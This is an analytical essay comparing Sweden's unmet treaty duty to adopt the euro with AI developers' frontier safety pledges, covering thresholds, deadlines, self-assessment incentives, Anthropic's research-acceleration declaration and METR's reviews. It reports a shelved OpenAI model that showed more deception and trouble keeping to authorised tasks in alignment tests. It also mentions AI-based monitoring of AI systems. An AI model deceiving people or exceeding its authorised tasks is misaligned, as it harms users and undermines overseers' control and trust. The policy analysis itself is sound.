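The second of the eight undertakings was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It has no separate deadline. On a strict reading, the thresholds were due in February 2025 along with the framework, because the framework had to show how the company had met its commitments. The Midas Project graded the companies on something like that basis. In practice, a company could publish a framework on time but leave the thresholds vague or omit them.

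METR has compared the contents of the published policies. The table covers only the 16 companies that signed in Seoul and is current as of December 2025.

| What the company had published | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A frontier safety policy | 10 |
| Safeguards for models in use | 10 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Capability thresholds | 8 |
| When or how often it will test models | 8 |
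| Conditions for halting development | 6 |

Fewer companies make the promises that are harder to keep. Every company with a policy describes safeguards, which it would probably want for commercial reasons anyway, but only six say when they would stop developing a model. That number may be out of date. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier pledges to pause.

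METR's comparison records only whether an element is present, which is an easy test to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter one, scoring the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

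Those scores partly reflect how young the field is, as Stelling and colleagues accept, and aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the typical framework was well below what companies had shown they could write.

The undertaking on outside assessors requires even less. Companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their risks and checking that they follow their frameworks. A company can meet this undertaking by explaining that nobody outside takes part. Internal checks were also scarce, with seven of the 12 frameworks scoring zero on the role of internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' study.

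Eight earlier commitments, made to the White House in 2023, had no deadline like the Paris summit. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52% overall but 17% for securing model weights. Companies may do more on security than they disclose, and the scoring differs too much from that of the other studies to show what a deadline would have added. The results do suggest that the kind of action matters, since companies scored much lower on expensive security work than on the commitments as a whole.

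Dates set by law have had much the same effect as the Paris deadline. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which states that it complies with the law, is dated 30 December. Anthropic published a separate compliance document shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher, who argues the Midas Project's side, calls it significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The law led both companies to publish on time but let them decide most of what the documents contained.

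### Dates and events

A calendar date suits a threshold pledge poorly because nobody knows when a model will reach the threshold. Suppose a developer promised to have safeguards against biological misuse by the end of 2027. If its model acquired the dangerous ability in 2026, the safeguards would arrive a year late. If the ability came in 2030, the developer would have paid for them three years early. Setting a date would also remove the pledge's appeal to sceptics.

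Deadlines work better for preparatory steps. A developer can promise to define its thresholds by a certain day, or to test its models at regular intervals, without knowing what the tests will find. Anthropic's policy has required a risk report every three to six months since February 2026. The policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals for the coming months and years, though Williams and Freund note that Anthropic does not treat those goals as hard commitments. The risk reports resemble the EU's regular convergence reports. Neither kind of report forces the pledger to act, but a regular schedule makes it harder to avoid the question of whether to act.

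The alternative is to tie the duty to an event, such as the release of the next model. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before or at its release, as a speaker explains in *The EU Code of Practice*. An event-based limit keeps pace with the technology because a company has to do the work for every model it releases, whether that is four in a year or none.

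If a safety commitment is due before a model's release, the developer cannot put it off for long, because AI developers need to release models to earn money. States with a duty to adopt the euro face no similar pressure, because they can keep their own currencies and remain in the EU indefinitely. Entry to the EU could have been the deadline, but the accession treaties left euro adoption for later.

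The weakness of an event-based limit is that the company helps decide what counts as the event. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start. If so, the public had used the model for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it.

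xAI's August 2025 framework had a more precise limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The release was public and the number was clear, but xAI still decided which releases the rule covered. Anthropic had once used an event of a different kind, promising to define the tests for its next safety level before its models reached it, but it later dropped that promise.

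A deadline tied only to public release can also come too late. A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it, and thieves could steal its weights during that time. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads widely inside the company. A test required every six months would be due even if the company released nothing.

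## How Sweden stays out while meeting the economic tests

Since receiving its derogation in 1998, Sweden has kept the krona by staying out of ERM II and leaving its central bank law incompatible with the EU treaties. Its governments have openly defended this by saying that Swedish voters do not want the euro.

### Joining the EU without an opt-out

Denmark and the United Kingdom already had their opt-outs when Sweden began negotiating EU membership in February 1993, but Sweden did not ask for one. According to the Swedish Government's bill *Sweden and Economic and Monetary Union* (1997), the government and opposition of the time thought a unilateral declaration more suitable. Sweden declared that it would take its final position on the euro later, in the light of events and "in accordance with the provisions in the Treaty". The negotiators recorded the declaration in their minutes, and a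 minister told the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, that the final decision would be the Riksdag's.

Before the November 1994 referendum on EU membership, Swedish voters were told that a Yes would not automatically take the country into the monetary union. But the other member states had not agreed to exempt Sweden. It joined the EU in January 1995 with the same treaty duty to adopt the euro as Austria and Finland, which joined on the same day and adopted it in 1999.

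The government then asked a commission chaired by the economist Lars Calmfors to study the question. In November 1996 the commission advised waiting, because unemployment was high and a central bank that set its own interest rates could help protect Sweden from shocks that hit it harder than its neighbours. In its 1997 bill, the government also recommended staying out. It judged the economy strong enough to take part but public support too weak. The Riksdag agreed that Sweden would not join in 1999.

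In the same bill, the government acknowledged that any state found to fulfil the conditions in 1998 would have "both the right and the obligation to participate". Sweden could therefore stay out lawfully only if it failed a test. According to Indruchová, it failed two in May 1998: exchange rate stability, because the krona was outside the exchange rate mechanism, and the independence of its central bank, the Riksbank.

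### The 2003 referendum

Swedish law did not require a referendum on the euro. Aylott, in *The Swedish Referendum on EMU of September 14 2003*, attributes the vote to a split in the governing Social Democratic party, which left the decision to the electorate to avoid a damaging fight. In 2000 the party had set two further conditions of its own for supporting the euro: more disciplined wage-setting and new tools for steadying the economy. Late in 2002, when favourable polls and a recent election victory made a referendum look winnable, the party's executive declared both conditions met, though Aylott thinks it was far from obvious that they had been.

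Public opinion soon turned against the euro. In the referendum on 14 September 2003, 55.9% voted No and 42.0% Yes, on a turnout of 82.6%. Three days earlier a man had murdered the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, the most persuasive campaigner for the euro. The No side had led the polls by so much for so long that nobody thought her death changed the outcome much. Opponents of the euro attacked the ECB as secretive and unaccountable, and pointed out that European economies outside the euro area were doing better than those inside. In an exit poll, voters most often named democracy and the Swedish economy as very important issues.

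Two weeks before the vote, Prime Minister Göran Persson and the leader of the Liberals argued that a No would be hard to reverse, because Sweden could not hold another referendum until 2010 and would then need three years to prepare for the euro. Sweden has not held another referendum on the euro in the 23 years since the vote.

### The June 2026 assessment

Sweden still fails the two tests it failed in 1998. The table gives the European Commission's findings, and the last column shows who could change each result.

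| Test | Requirement | Sweden | Result | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation, year to May 2026 | At most 2.7% | 2.2% | Pass | – |
| Public finances | No excessive deficit decision | None; deficit 1.3% of GDP and debt 35.1% in 2025 | Pass | – |
| Average long-term interest rate, year to May 2026 | At most 5.1% | 2.6% | Pass | – |
| Exchange rate | Two years in ERM II | Outside | Fail | The government, by applying; the existing participants must agree |
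| National law | Compatible with the treaties | Not fully compatible | Fail | The Riksdag |

Sweden would fail the exchange rate test however steady the krona was, because it has not joined ERM II. In May 2026 the krona was 7% stronger against the euro than two years earlier, which would fit within the mechanism's 15% band. The krona has moved much further over longer periods. A euro cost 8.3 kronor in August 2012 and 11.8 in September 2023, so a government that promised to defend a central rate would give up some real freedom.

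Under Swedish law the Riksdag must approve how the Riksbank specifies its price stability objective, which the ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* (2026) treats as inconsistent with the Riksbank's independence. Swedish law also does not recognise the ECB's powers over monetary policy, foreign reserves and banknotes. The Riksdag could have dealt with much of this when it passed a new Riksbank Act, in force since 2023, but chose not to.

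Some of the provisions are in the constitution, which the Riksdag can amend only by voting twice with a general election in between. The next regular election is in September 2030. Sweden controls whether it passes the legal test, but even a government that wanted the euro would need several years to pass it, unless it called an early election.

### Why Denmark is closer to the euro

Denmark negotiated its opt-out as part of the Maastricht Treaty. Danish voters still rejected the treaty in June 1992, and the government later gave notice that it would use the opt-out. In 2000, 53% of voters rejected the euro itself. Denmark has nevertheless kept the krone in ERM II since the mechanism began in 1999, and Indruchová describes the country as in effect a member of the euro area.

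| | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to adopt the euro | Yes | No |
| Referendum on the euro | 55.9% against (2003) | 53% against (2000) |
| ERM II | Never joined | Member since 1999 |
| Central bank independence | Not fully compatible (2026) | Requirement met (1998, the latest assessment) |
| Regular EU assessment | At least every two years | Only if Denmark asks |

Denmark had tied its currency to Germany's long before the euro existed, and its opt-out also makes ERM II safer for Denmark than for Sweden. The Danish krone can stay in the mechanism indefinitely because the EU can start the procedure for adopting the euro only at Denmark's request.

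Sweden has no such protection. If it spent two years in ERM II and amended its laws, it would probably pass every test, and the Council could end its derogation by qualified majority. Sweden could still veto the conversion rate, but it would then be openly refusing to keep its pledge. The duty to adopt the euro therefore gives a reluctant government a reason to avoid the preparatory steps. An AI developer that must act once a test reveals a dangerous capability has a similar reason to delay the test.

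### Does the duty to adopt include a duty to prepare?

Lawyers who think Sweden is in breach argue from the pledge's purpose that a duty to adopt the euro would mean little if a state could avoid it by never applying to ERM II. Louis, a legal scholar whom Indruchová cites, argues that states without an opt-out must do everything needed to be able to join, and that Sweden's deliberate refusal may be an infringement. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union supports this view by requiring states to take appropriate measures to fulfil their treaty obligations and to refrain from anything that could jeopardise the Union's objectives.

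The Swedish Government took the opposite view of ERM II in 1997, writing that there was "no legal obligation" to take part. The EU leaders' resolution on ERM II, under which participation is voluntary but expected, mostly supports Sweden's view. The entry procedure supports it too, because a state can't be obliged to enter a mechanism from which the other participants can exclude it. At most, it could have a duty to apply. The treaty also doesn't require a state to begin its two years in the mechanism.

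The government also questioned whether the exchange rate test still made sense. When governments agreed the treaty, currencies could move only 2.25% either side of their central rates, but in 1993 the band was widened to 15%. In 1998 EU leaders admitted Finland and Italy although neither had spent the required two years in the exchange rate mechanism. They might have made the same allowance for Sweden if it had wanted to join.

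The EU institutions have been firmer about the general duty to adopt the euro than about joining ERM II. In the announcement of its June 2026 report, reproduced in *El informe de convergencia examina los avances de los Estados miembros*, the Commission lists Sweden among five states "legally committed to adopting the euro". Yet it sets no timetable, and in its finding on the exchange rate test it does not call Sweden's absence from ERM II a breach. The ECB goes somewhat further and considers that this commitment implies that states "must strive to fulfil all the convergence criteria", which include two years in ERM II.

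Article 131 of the TFEU requires member states to make their national laws compatible with the EU treaties, and the ECB holds that Sweden has been under this obligation since 1 June 1998. The Riksdag's failure to amend the law is much easier to call a breach than the government's failure to join ERM II, because the duty to amend is written in the treaty, has a starting date, and can be carried out without anyone else's consent.

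Any duty to apply to ERM II has to be inferred, and without a deadline it is hard to say when Sweden would have broken it. Sweden could answer that it will apply later, but that is less convincing after 28 years, particularly when its stated policy is to wait until its voters approve. No court has settled the question, because the Commission has never brought a case.

### The democratic defence

Sweden's best argument is that it never hid its position. It made its declaration before it joined, and the other governments knew what the declaration said when they admitted it. In June 1995 Sweden sent the EU an economic programme, which repeated that the Riksdag would decide on the euro. The Council published an opinion on the programme that September without commenting on this point. Swedes who voted for EU membership in 1994 did so on the understanding that the euro would be a separate decision.

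The government was also willing to put public opinion ahead of its own economic judgement. In 1997 it thought the country was ready, and nearly half of the organisations and authorities that responded to the Calmfors report wanted to join at the start. The government accepted that Sweden would lose some influence in the EU by staying out, but argued that forcing through such a large step without public support would damage confidence in Sweden's political system and in the EU itself. Pipkorn, another lawyer cited by Indruchová, argues that forcing the single currency on a state with serious constitutional difficulties would go against the Community's usual practice.

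These are good reasons for the EU not to compel Sweden, but they do not remove the duty. A unilateral declaration cannot amend a treaty, and this one promised to respect the treaty's provisions. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to carry out a treaty, and the 2003 referendum was not binding even in Swedish law. Sweden could have asked for an opt-out in 1993, or asked the other states to add one after 2003. An opt-out would have made its legal position match what its governments had told voters.

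The Baltic governments adopted the euro against majority opinion, which Sweden's government declined to do. Who behaved better depends on how much weight one gives to a treaty that parliament has ratified relative to voters' later objections to part of it.

### The debate after the September 2026 election

Euro adoption returned to Swedish politics before the election. In January 2026 the finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, promised that her party, the Moderates, would appoint a commission on the euro if it stayed in power. A recent study had concluded that the potential benefits now outweighed the risks, according to Reuters' *Swedish finance minister wants to look at pros and cons of euro* (2026). The next month Svantesson said that Sweden would not adopt the euro within two years but that it was right to evaluate the idea because the world was unpredictable, according to Bonini's *Sweden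 now considers adopting the euro* (2026).

Calmfors (2026) has also reopened the question in *Time for Swedish Euro Membership?*, which brings together new work by economists and political scientists. The book's starting point is that much has changed since the 1990s: Sweden's economy is stronger and more closely tied to the world economy, more countries use the euro, and the geopolitical situation is very different.

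The new government has promised only to study the euro. The Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals presented their coalition agreement on 27 November. It provides for an inquiry into the euro's advantages and disadvantages but sets no date for a referendum or for entry (Pedersen, *Will Sweden join the euro?*, 2026). Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson confirmed the plan to parliament on 4 December (Xinhua, *Sweden to study whether to adopt euro*, 2026).

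Only the Liberals have campaigned to adopt the euro. They want the government to start preparing and to hold a referendum on election day in 2030. In March the Sweden Democrats, who do not share their view of the euro, promised them both an inquiry and a 2030 referendum. But the Sweden Democrats are not in the new cabinet, and the coalition agreement includes only the inquiry. The Centre Party, now in government, campaigned for a No in 2003. The four governing parties hold 136 of the Riksdag's 349 seats, so they would need votes from other parties to change any of the laws on the ECB's list.

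Even if Swedes voted Yes in a 2030 referendum, Sweden would not adopt the euro quickly. If it waited for the result, entered ERM II early in 2031 and then followed Bulgaria's calendar, it would adopt the euro in January 2034 at the earliest. To keep to that schedule, the Riksdag would be wise to hold its first vote on the constitutional changes before the 2030 election, without yet knowing the referendum result.

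The inquiry's task is also to examine whether Sweden should adopt the euro, even though the treaty already requires it to. A government that regarded the duty as binding would ask when and how to adopt it.

### Why the polls disagree

In a May 2026 poll by Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, 28.7% of Swedes said they would vote for the euro and 52.1% said they would vote against it. Support had fallen from 32.0% a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Fewer Swedes want to join euro, poll shows* (2026). People also cite a much higher figure, 51% in favour, and usually attribute it to Eurobarometer, the EU's own survey series.

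Undecided voters explain only part of the difference. European Pravda's *Більшість шведів не підтримує вступ країни до єврозони* (2026) reported that 19.2% of respondents in the Swedish survey did not know how they would vote. Leaving them out raises support for the euro to about 36%. Even if all of them chose the euro, support would reach only 47.9%.

The wording of the question probably matters more. Statistics Sweden asks people how they would vote on replacing the krona. Eurobarometer regularly asks whether they are for or against a European economic and monetary union with a single currency, the euro. A Swede can approve of the euro for the EU and still want to keep the krona. Differences in timing and in how the pollsters choose and contact people may add to the gap.

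The Swedish survey is the better guide to a referendum result because its question is about the vote itself. It is still of little use for predicting a vote in 2030, because opinion can reverse within months, as it did before the 2003 referendum after moving strongly towards the euro for two years.

### What contract law would do

Courts have long dealt with people who make a conditional promise and then control whether the condition is met. The national contract law rules for such promises show what the EU could have written into the treaty, though they do not govern Sweden's treaty duty.

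Under Article 1304-2 of the French Civil Code, an obligation is void if its condition depends only on the debtor's will. A promise to sell a house "if I feel like it" is therefore void. If the rule applied to Sweden, it would void the duty to adopt the euro instead of enforcing it.

Sweden probably would not fall under that rule, however, because its inflation and interest rates depend partly on markets, the other participants must admit it to ERM II, and the Council makes the final decision. An AI developer's threshold pledge could come closer to an empty promise in the French sense if the developer alone defines the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it.

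Under Article 1304-3, a condition is treated as fulfilled if a party with an interest in its failing prevents it from being met. French courts often apply this rule to home buyers who agree to a purchase on condition that they get a mortgage. A buyer who never applies for a loan that fits the terms of the agreement can't get out of the purchase on the grounds that no bank has lent the money.

Sweden's failure to apply to ERM II looks much like the buyer's failure to apply for a loan. On that reading, Sweden's duty to adopt the euro would now be due. Sweden could reply that the buyer had agreed to seek a loan, whereas EU leaders had expressly called ERM II voluntary. Treating the test as passed would also create a practical problem, because the two years in ERM II are meant to show the other euro countries that the krona can hold a stable rate. Those countries would have to accept Sweden without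 that evidence, so a court order to apply would suit the case better.

Common-law countries have a similar rule, the prevention doctrine, under which a party generally cannot benefit from a condition's failure if it wrongfully caused that failure. The American version, in section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, applies when a party's breach contributes materially to the failure. Under this rule, if the ECB is right that Sweden has been obliged since 1998 to amend its laws, Sweden could not rely on their incompatibility as a reason to stay out. It could still rely on being outside ERM II unless it also had a duty to apply, a point on which Louis and the Swedish Government disagree.

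The British courts have moved away from treating a condition as fulfilled when one party prevents it from being met. In *Mackay v Dick* (1881), a buyer agreed to take a digging machine if it passed a trial on his site, then failed to provide a proper place for the trial. The House of Lords, on appeal from Scotland, made him pay the price. But in *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury November* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that English law has no general rule that treats the condition as fulfilled in such cases. The injured party can instead claim damages for the breach. Damages would be of little use against Sweden, even if a court found that it had a duty to apply to ERM II, because another member state would have to show how much money it had lost from Sweden keeping the krona.

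## Who declares that the condition is met

The EU institutions that assess euro candidates have turned down a government that badly wanted to join, but most AI developers have no comparable outside body to decide whether the conditions in their pledges are met.

### Lithuania's refusal and Greece's admission

Lithuania asked for an assessment in March 2006, hoping to adopt the euro the following January. Its deficit was 0.5% of GDP, its public debt was under 20%, and its currency had held steady against the euro through almost two years in ERM II. But inflation had averaged 2.7% over the year to March. The three EU states with the lowest inflation were Sweden (0.9%), Finland (1.0%) and Poland (1.5%), so the limit was:

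(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.5) ÷ 3 + 1.5 = 2.63, or 2.6% after rounding.

The Commission and the ECB turned Lithuania down because its inflation was a tenth of a percentage point above the limit, and the country did not adopt the euro until 2015. The treaty also requires low inflation to be sustainable, and the Commission expected Lithuania's to rise. It reached 5.8% in 2007 and 11.1% in 2008. The decision looked harsh at the time because two of the three countries used to set the limit did not use the euro, while Spain and Greece, which did, had higher inflation than Lithuania.

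EU governments approved Greece's entry into the euro in June 2000 based on a deficit figure that turned out to be wrong. Greece's reported deficit for 1999 was 1.6% of GDP. After a new Greek government ordered an audit of the public finances in 2004, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, raised the 1999 figure to 3.4%, above the 3% reference value. The earlier accounts had left out some military spending and overstated the surplus of the social security funds. The politicians who had taken Greece into the euro objected that part of the increase came from a new method that counted military equipment when Greece paid for it rather than when it arrived.

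The Commission and the ECB were independent of Greece, but they assessed numbers that Greek officials had compiled. Eurostat could question a country's accounts but had little power to inspect the records behind them. EU governments strengthened that power only in 2010, after Greece had revised its numbers a second time, by a much larger amount.

The assessors also had their own interests. In 1998 they read the debt test generously for Belgium and Italy, whose exclusion would have disrupted the launch of the euro. In 2006 they kept Lithuania out, which caused very little disruption elsewhere.

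### Which way a pledger leans

Lithuania and Greece wanted the euro, so they had a reason to present the tests as passed. Sweden's governments have not wanted it, so they have had no reason to dispute the finding that Sweden falls short. In general, whether a pledger leans towards "met" or "not met" depends on whether it wants what follows from declaring the condition met.

An assessor can favor one conclusion without lying. Assessors choose the tests, decide how hard to look and judge when the evidence is good enough, and most people check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one.

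| Statement to be judged | What follows if it is true | Answer the pledger leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| A state that wants the euro meets the criteria | It can join | Yes |
| A state that does not want the euro meets the criteria | It has to join | No |
| A model has reached a capability threshold | Costly safeguards, or a pause | No |
| A model has passed the safety test for release | The developer can sell it | Yes |

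An AI developer therefore has a reason to conclude that its model is too weak to be dangerous and, if the model is dangerous, that the safeguards are strong enough.

Sweden stalls by keeping the condition unmet, but a developer cannot do the same because it wants capable models. It can instead stall when it tests a model, interprets the results or announces them. It might postpone a test, or run one without trying hard to bring out the model's full ability, which produces a low score that looks reassuring. It might also compare the results with a baseline that makes them look less worrying, or keep a borderline result to itself.

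Outside assessment should therefore do more for AI pledges than it does for the euro duty. The Commission's finding on Sweden is accurate but changes nothing, because Sweden is outside ERM II. An independent assessor, however, could discover that an AI model already has an ability its developer has not declared.

### The pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy and led the policy's February 2026 rewrite, has described this pressure from inside the company. The old policy's next two thresholds concerned more dangerous help with weapons and AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. People at the company generally understood that crossing them would mean protecting the model's weights against state-backed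 thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years.

Declaring a threshold reached could therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky thought it would have done the public little good. He felt "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessment in both of the directions in the table: to declare that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, and to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls as a result.

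His account of the pressure is more convincing than his assurance about its effects. Admitting the pressure was awkward for his employer, although it also helped him argue for a policy with lighter consequences. The assurance is another self-assessment, from someone who advised on the decisions. Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, accept that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that its thresholds had been reached.

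Lighter consequences were not enough to produce well-supported conclusions. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and its first risk report under the new policy rated the risk from automated research as low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. The review showed that Anthropic had reached the convenient answer on weak evidence, but it did not show that the risk was high.

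### The grey zone

Karnofsky gives another reason why declarations are difficult, which would apply even if every assessor were impartial. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a compelling case that it is high.

Karnofsky gives biological weapons as an example. Anthropic entered the zone of uncertainty in May 2025 and was still in it in February 2026, despite work that included a well-resourced randomised trial. These policies originally assumed a clearer line, which a model would cross early enough for the developer to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks that assumption was a mistake.

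The euro tests have borderline cases too, but their rules settle them. Lithuania's inflation, for example, was either above 2.6% or not. When an AI developer doesn't know whether a danger is real, the outcome depends on where its policy places the burden of proof. If the developer must act unless it can rule the danger out, it has to apply the safeguards, but if it must act only once it has shown the danger to be real, it can carry on as before.

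### Two decisions that went against the developer's interest

In May 2025 Anthropic followed the stricter rule. When it released Claude Opus 4, it switched on the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having established that the model had reached the threshold. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4, and it treated that as sufficient reason to apply the safeguards.

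The safeguards took real effort. Across its products, Anthropic ran classifiers, which are separate models that block certain weapons-related requests. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make the model weights harder to steal. Several departments had to cooperate, and customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become as resistant to weapons-related misuse without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the work.

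In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI announced this failure even though a developer is inclined to declare that its own model has passed such a test.

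Neither decision required an indefinite halt. Anthropic had its safeguards ready, so it released Opus 4 on the day it switched them on. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had a commercial reason to hold the earlier model back, since customers don't want software that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. The two cases are good evidence that a developer will rule against itself when that requires some engineering work or a delay of weeks. They are little evidence of how it would rule if that required a pause of years, the situation in which Karnofsky felt the pressure.

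### How Anthropic declared its research threshold met

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the two ways to meet it under the policy then in force. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate.

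Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without a significant contribution from AI and the fastest sustained progress it ever made without such a contribution. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it made the declaration in its prospectus. Its position changed within weeks:

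| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | First prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
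| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two positions are compatible because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's whole rate of progress. According to Zinner, Anthropic based the determination on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

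A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark results reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend would always act late. This had already happened to Anthropic, which admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. The EU's assessors also look ahead, as when they judged that Lithuania's inflation would rise.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The Commission publishes its inflation forecasts, so anyone can later check whether they were right.

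Anthropic could have kept describing the evidence as uncertain, but it gave the answer that a developer is expected to avoid. This supports self-assessment less than it first appears to, because Anthropic's incentives had changed. When Williams and Freund described the policy in March, reaching this threshold committed Anthropic to pursuing goals in its own safety roadmap, but not to pausing. The plans that Zinner lists for the threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and ambitious security research. These could be useful, but they do not stop the company from training its next model.

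The prospectus gave Anthropic a reason to lean towards declaring the threshold met. American securities law makes a company liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so an unnecessary warning is safer than a missing one. Anthropic stood to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, based on the 801 million new shares listed on the cover of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Some investors may also have liked a company whose products speed up its own research. The declaration may still have been sincere, but Anthropic made it when doing so required fairly little of it and staying silent was risky. The case is therefore not evidence of what the company would do if a declaration required it to stop.

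### What METR found

METR had been examining the same question with Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in. It also reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. The assessment ran for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR received test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

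Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate drops to 1.4 if the analysis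 includes other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It estimated, much more tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI assistance's share.

With a threshold at 2, an assessor could use these numbers to defend whichever answer they preferred. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on observed progress. Anthropic declared four days later that it had crossed the threshold, but relied on expected progress.

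The choice of measure matters as much as the number. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it does not contradict a doubling in the pace of capability growth. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which overall capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means algorithmic progress has tripled. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

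Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers make the easiest improvements first. Anthropic could therefore accurately describe the same situation as staff working ten times faster or as models improving about twice as fast. Anthropic uses the second measure for its threshold and warns readers of its policy not to confuse the two.

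### The August risk report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August assessment with a private one. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

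METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

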